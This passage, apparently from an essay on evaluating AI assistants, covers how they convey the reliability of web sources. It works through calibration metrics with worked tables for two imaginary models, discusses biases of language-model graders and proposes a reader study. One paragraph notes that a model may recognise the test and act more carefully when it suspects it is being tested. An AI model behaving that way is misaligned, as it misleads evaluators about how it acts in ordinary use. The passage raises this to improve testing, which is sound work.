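where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. If an assistant sounds 90% sure in 50 answers and 60% sure in another 50, and is right in 40 and 30 of them, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

### Two imaginary models

Suppose the test gives each of 40 tips five source labels, making 200 items. The satirical site and the novel account for 80 of them. The other 120 are split equally among the reference book, with 38 right, the manual, with 36, and the forum, with 22. Each of these 120 items has one condition in its text, and the 40 from the manual also require an engineer's training, which only the label reveals, making 160 conditions in total. Answers should describe the source for the 80 forum and manual items.

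One model varies its wording, so readers take it to be 98% sure of the reference book's tips, 80% sure of the manual's and 50% sure of the forum's. The other model passes on every tip with the same caveat, "This usually works, but information from the web may be inaccurate," which readers take to mean it is 80% sure. The table excludes the prompts with a second page, and the ECE covers only the 120 items from sincere sources.

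| Measure | Model that varies its wording | Model that hedges everything |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |
| Description accuracy | 60 of 80 (75%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Conditions kept | 136 of 160 (85%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Needless-warning rate | 12 of 200 (6%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| ECE | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ECE with one bin per kind of source | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The model that hedges everything is perfectly calibrated, because it always sounds 80% sure and exactly 80% of the tips (96 of 120) are right. But its wording doesn't help a reader tell a reference book from a forum. Grouping the answers by source shows this, because 80% is 15 points too low for the reference book, 10 too low for the manual and 25 too high for the forum. Researchers often also measure discriminability, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds surer than a randomly chosen wrong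 one, with ties counting as half. It is 78% for the first model and 50%, no better than chance, for the second.

The row for conditions also overstates how well the second model did. That model copied all 120 conditions in the text but missed all 40 that depended on the label, so the tester should report the two kinds separately. The tester should also report the share of sincere items that each model answered, because a model that replied "I don't know" 200 times would repeat no jokes and give no needless warnings.

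Two hundred items give only a rough estimate. With 8 failures in 80, the true repeat rate could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 19%. The uncertainty is larger if the five versions of a tip tend to succeed or fail together.

### Turning wording into a number

The table assumes that readers take "usually" to mean 80%. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how readers interpret such words. They had four models write thousands of answers expressing different degrees of doubt, and online workers rated how confident each answer sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for the best prompt they tried with GPT-5 (mean squared errors of about 51 and 183).

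The small model needs little compute and is clearly better, but the data make its task look easier than it is. Tao and colleagues discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings by removing careless workers and dropping any rating far from the average for its intended level of confidence. Some of those outliers must have been honest, since the researchers say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

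Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore score a phrase as a spread of interpretations. A panel of three small language models rates the confidence of each answer three times, and the method records the average and how closely the ratings agree. It then corrects the average to match how often such answers are right, finds hedging phrases that convey the corrected confidence, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. With the best way of estimating confidence, a correction fitted on one set of questions cut calibration error by 30% to 62% on other sets.

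Those sets differed in subject and format, which doesn't show that the correction transfers from one kind of source to another. The correction uses only two fitted numbers, and neither depends on the source. Suppose a model sounds 90% sure of every tip, but the manual's tips are right 90% of the time and the forum's 55%. With equal numbers of each, the average accuracy is 72.5%, so the correction lowers the model's confidence in every tip to 72.5%. This removes the overall error, but the model now sounds 17.5 points too doubtful about the manual's tips and 17.5 points too sure of the forum's. The method could avoid this only if its estimate of the model's confidence already varied with the source. A tester can check for transfer by fitting the correction on manuals and reference books and measuring the error on forums.

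Asking for hedges in the prompt has mixed results. When Tao and colleagues told models to hedge if uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error on a set of hard factual questions fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while GPT-5's stayed at 0.47. Su and colleagues put their rule about labels into the prompt, and the rate of changed verdicts rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Most of the extra changes were abstentions, probably because the same prompt advised against giving a verdict when all the evidence had low ratings.

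### Who grades the answers

Someone has to decide whether each answer kept a condition or described its source correctly. Two hundred items in four formats, with ten runs each, make 8,000 answers, so most graders will be language models. The usual evidence for trusting them is that they agree with people, but agreement can be high by chance. If 10% of answers contain a needless warning, two graders who each flag a random tenth of them will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

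κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The random graders get 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 model graders in about 541,000 judgments. On a well-known set of chat answers that experts had compared in pairs, graders that agreed with the experts 85% of the time had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. The correction probably explains only part of that drop, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The 85% also excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. On a set with objectively correct answers, the best grader reached a kappa of 0.875.

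The form of the question matters at least as much as the choice of grader. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people applied a clear decision rule to 1,000 answers about research ethics and agreed with a kappa of 0.88, while two model graders agreed with each other at 0.94. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used more subjective scales, and the correlation between a model's scores and people's ranged from 0.58 for images to 0.16 for invented acronyms. Graders of the boiler test should therefore get questions such as "Does the answer tell the reader to let the boiler cool?" rather than "How well does the answer reflect its source?"

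Model graders have biases that bear directly on this test:

- They may react to the source. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements. The models largely agreed until the researchers named an author for each statement.
- They may punish hedges. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to correct answers cut the share that a small Llama model accepted from 95% to 48%. A larger Llama dropped only from 95% to 92%, and human graders ignored the phrases.
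- They may prefer their own writing, according to research that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews. It also cites a study in which a panel of small graders from different model families matched people better than one large grader.

Repeating the grading doesn't reveal such biases. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that a grader can give the same score every time and still agree poorly with people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the most repeatable graders that Norman and colleagues tested, yet it noticeably favoured answers based on their position.

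It is safer to use a separate grader for each measure and give each grader only what it needs. The grader that checks conditions gets the answer and a list of conditions, but not the label. Song and colleagues hid sources from their grader in this way, and it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The grader that checks the description needs the label. The grading study on hedges is from 2024, so newer graders may no longer have that bias. A tester can check by adding "probably" to some correct answers and seeing whether their grades fall. People should also regrade a random sample of the answers, especially those from satire.

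### What the test leaves out

Giving the model fixed pages makes the comparison fair but leaves the search untested. On the live web, the same question can bring up a forum one day and a manual another, so two answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the label. A tester can save the pages that a real search returned, then swap labels in the saved copies. Putting invented tips on the live web would test the whole system, but the bixonimania team showed how far such pages can spread.

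A model may also recognise the test, because a boiler that no other page mentions looks artificial. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score would overstate how careful it is in ordinary use. Mixing in real but obscure products would help, as would comparing the scores with answers that real users received when their search returned a known satirical site. Published test items can also end up in training data, which is a reason to generate new product names for each round, as Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest for their own benchmark.

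Long answers are even harder to test. If a report draws on ten pages and two give the same tip, changing the label on one may have no effect because the other still supports the tip. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) found something similar when they removed pages from the prompt. On questions that needed two pages, removing both did far more harm than removing either one. Duplicating a page also often left the answer unchanged but altered the model's stated confidence, so a tester who looks only at the advice would miss some effects. Testing ten pages one at a time takes 10 swaps, and testing every pair takes another 45.

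### A reader study

Even a perfect score can't show that anyone makes better decisions. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, experts rated the models' rebuttals as accurate, but the paper acknowledges that these ratings don't establish whether the rebuttals change what people believe or do. Some rebuttals were also so hard to read that they suited only an academic audience. If an answer in the boiler test were that hard to read, a condition in it would still count as kept, though many readers would miss it.

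The last check should therefore be an experiment with readers. Each participant gets a role, either a trained engineer with the right tools or a householder without them, and one of three answers based on the manual: the bare tip, the tip with a general warning, or the tip with its source and conditions. Participants then choose whether to open the valve, call an engineer or look for more information, and earn a small payment if the choice suits their role. Asking participants how much they liked the answer would be a poor substitute, since *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* found that users' ratings of models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

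The result to look for is

P(opens the valve | engineer) − P(opens the valve | householder).

A general warning might lower both probabilities from 80% to 50%, leaving no difference between them. An answer that states its conditions well should keep the first probability high and bring the second close to zero. If 70% of people choose well after reading the general warning and 80% do after reading the stated conditions, a study with about 290 people per answer would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

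Half of the participants should see the answer on a phone, where they may have to scroll to see the condition. A month later, the researchers should ask everyone again what to do about a whistling Morvane boiler, without showing the answer. The students in Hovland and Weiss's study had stopped connecting opinions with their sources by then, and some householders may likewise remember the quarter-turn but not the engineer.
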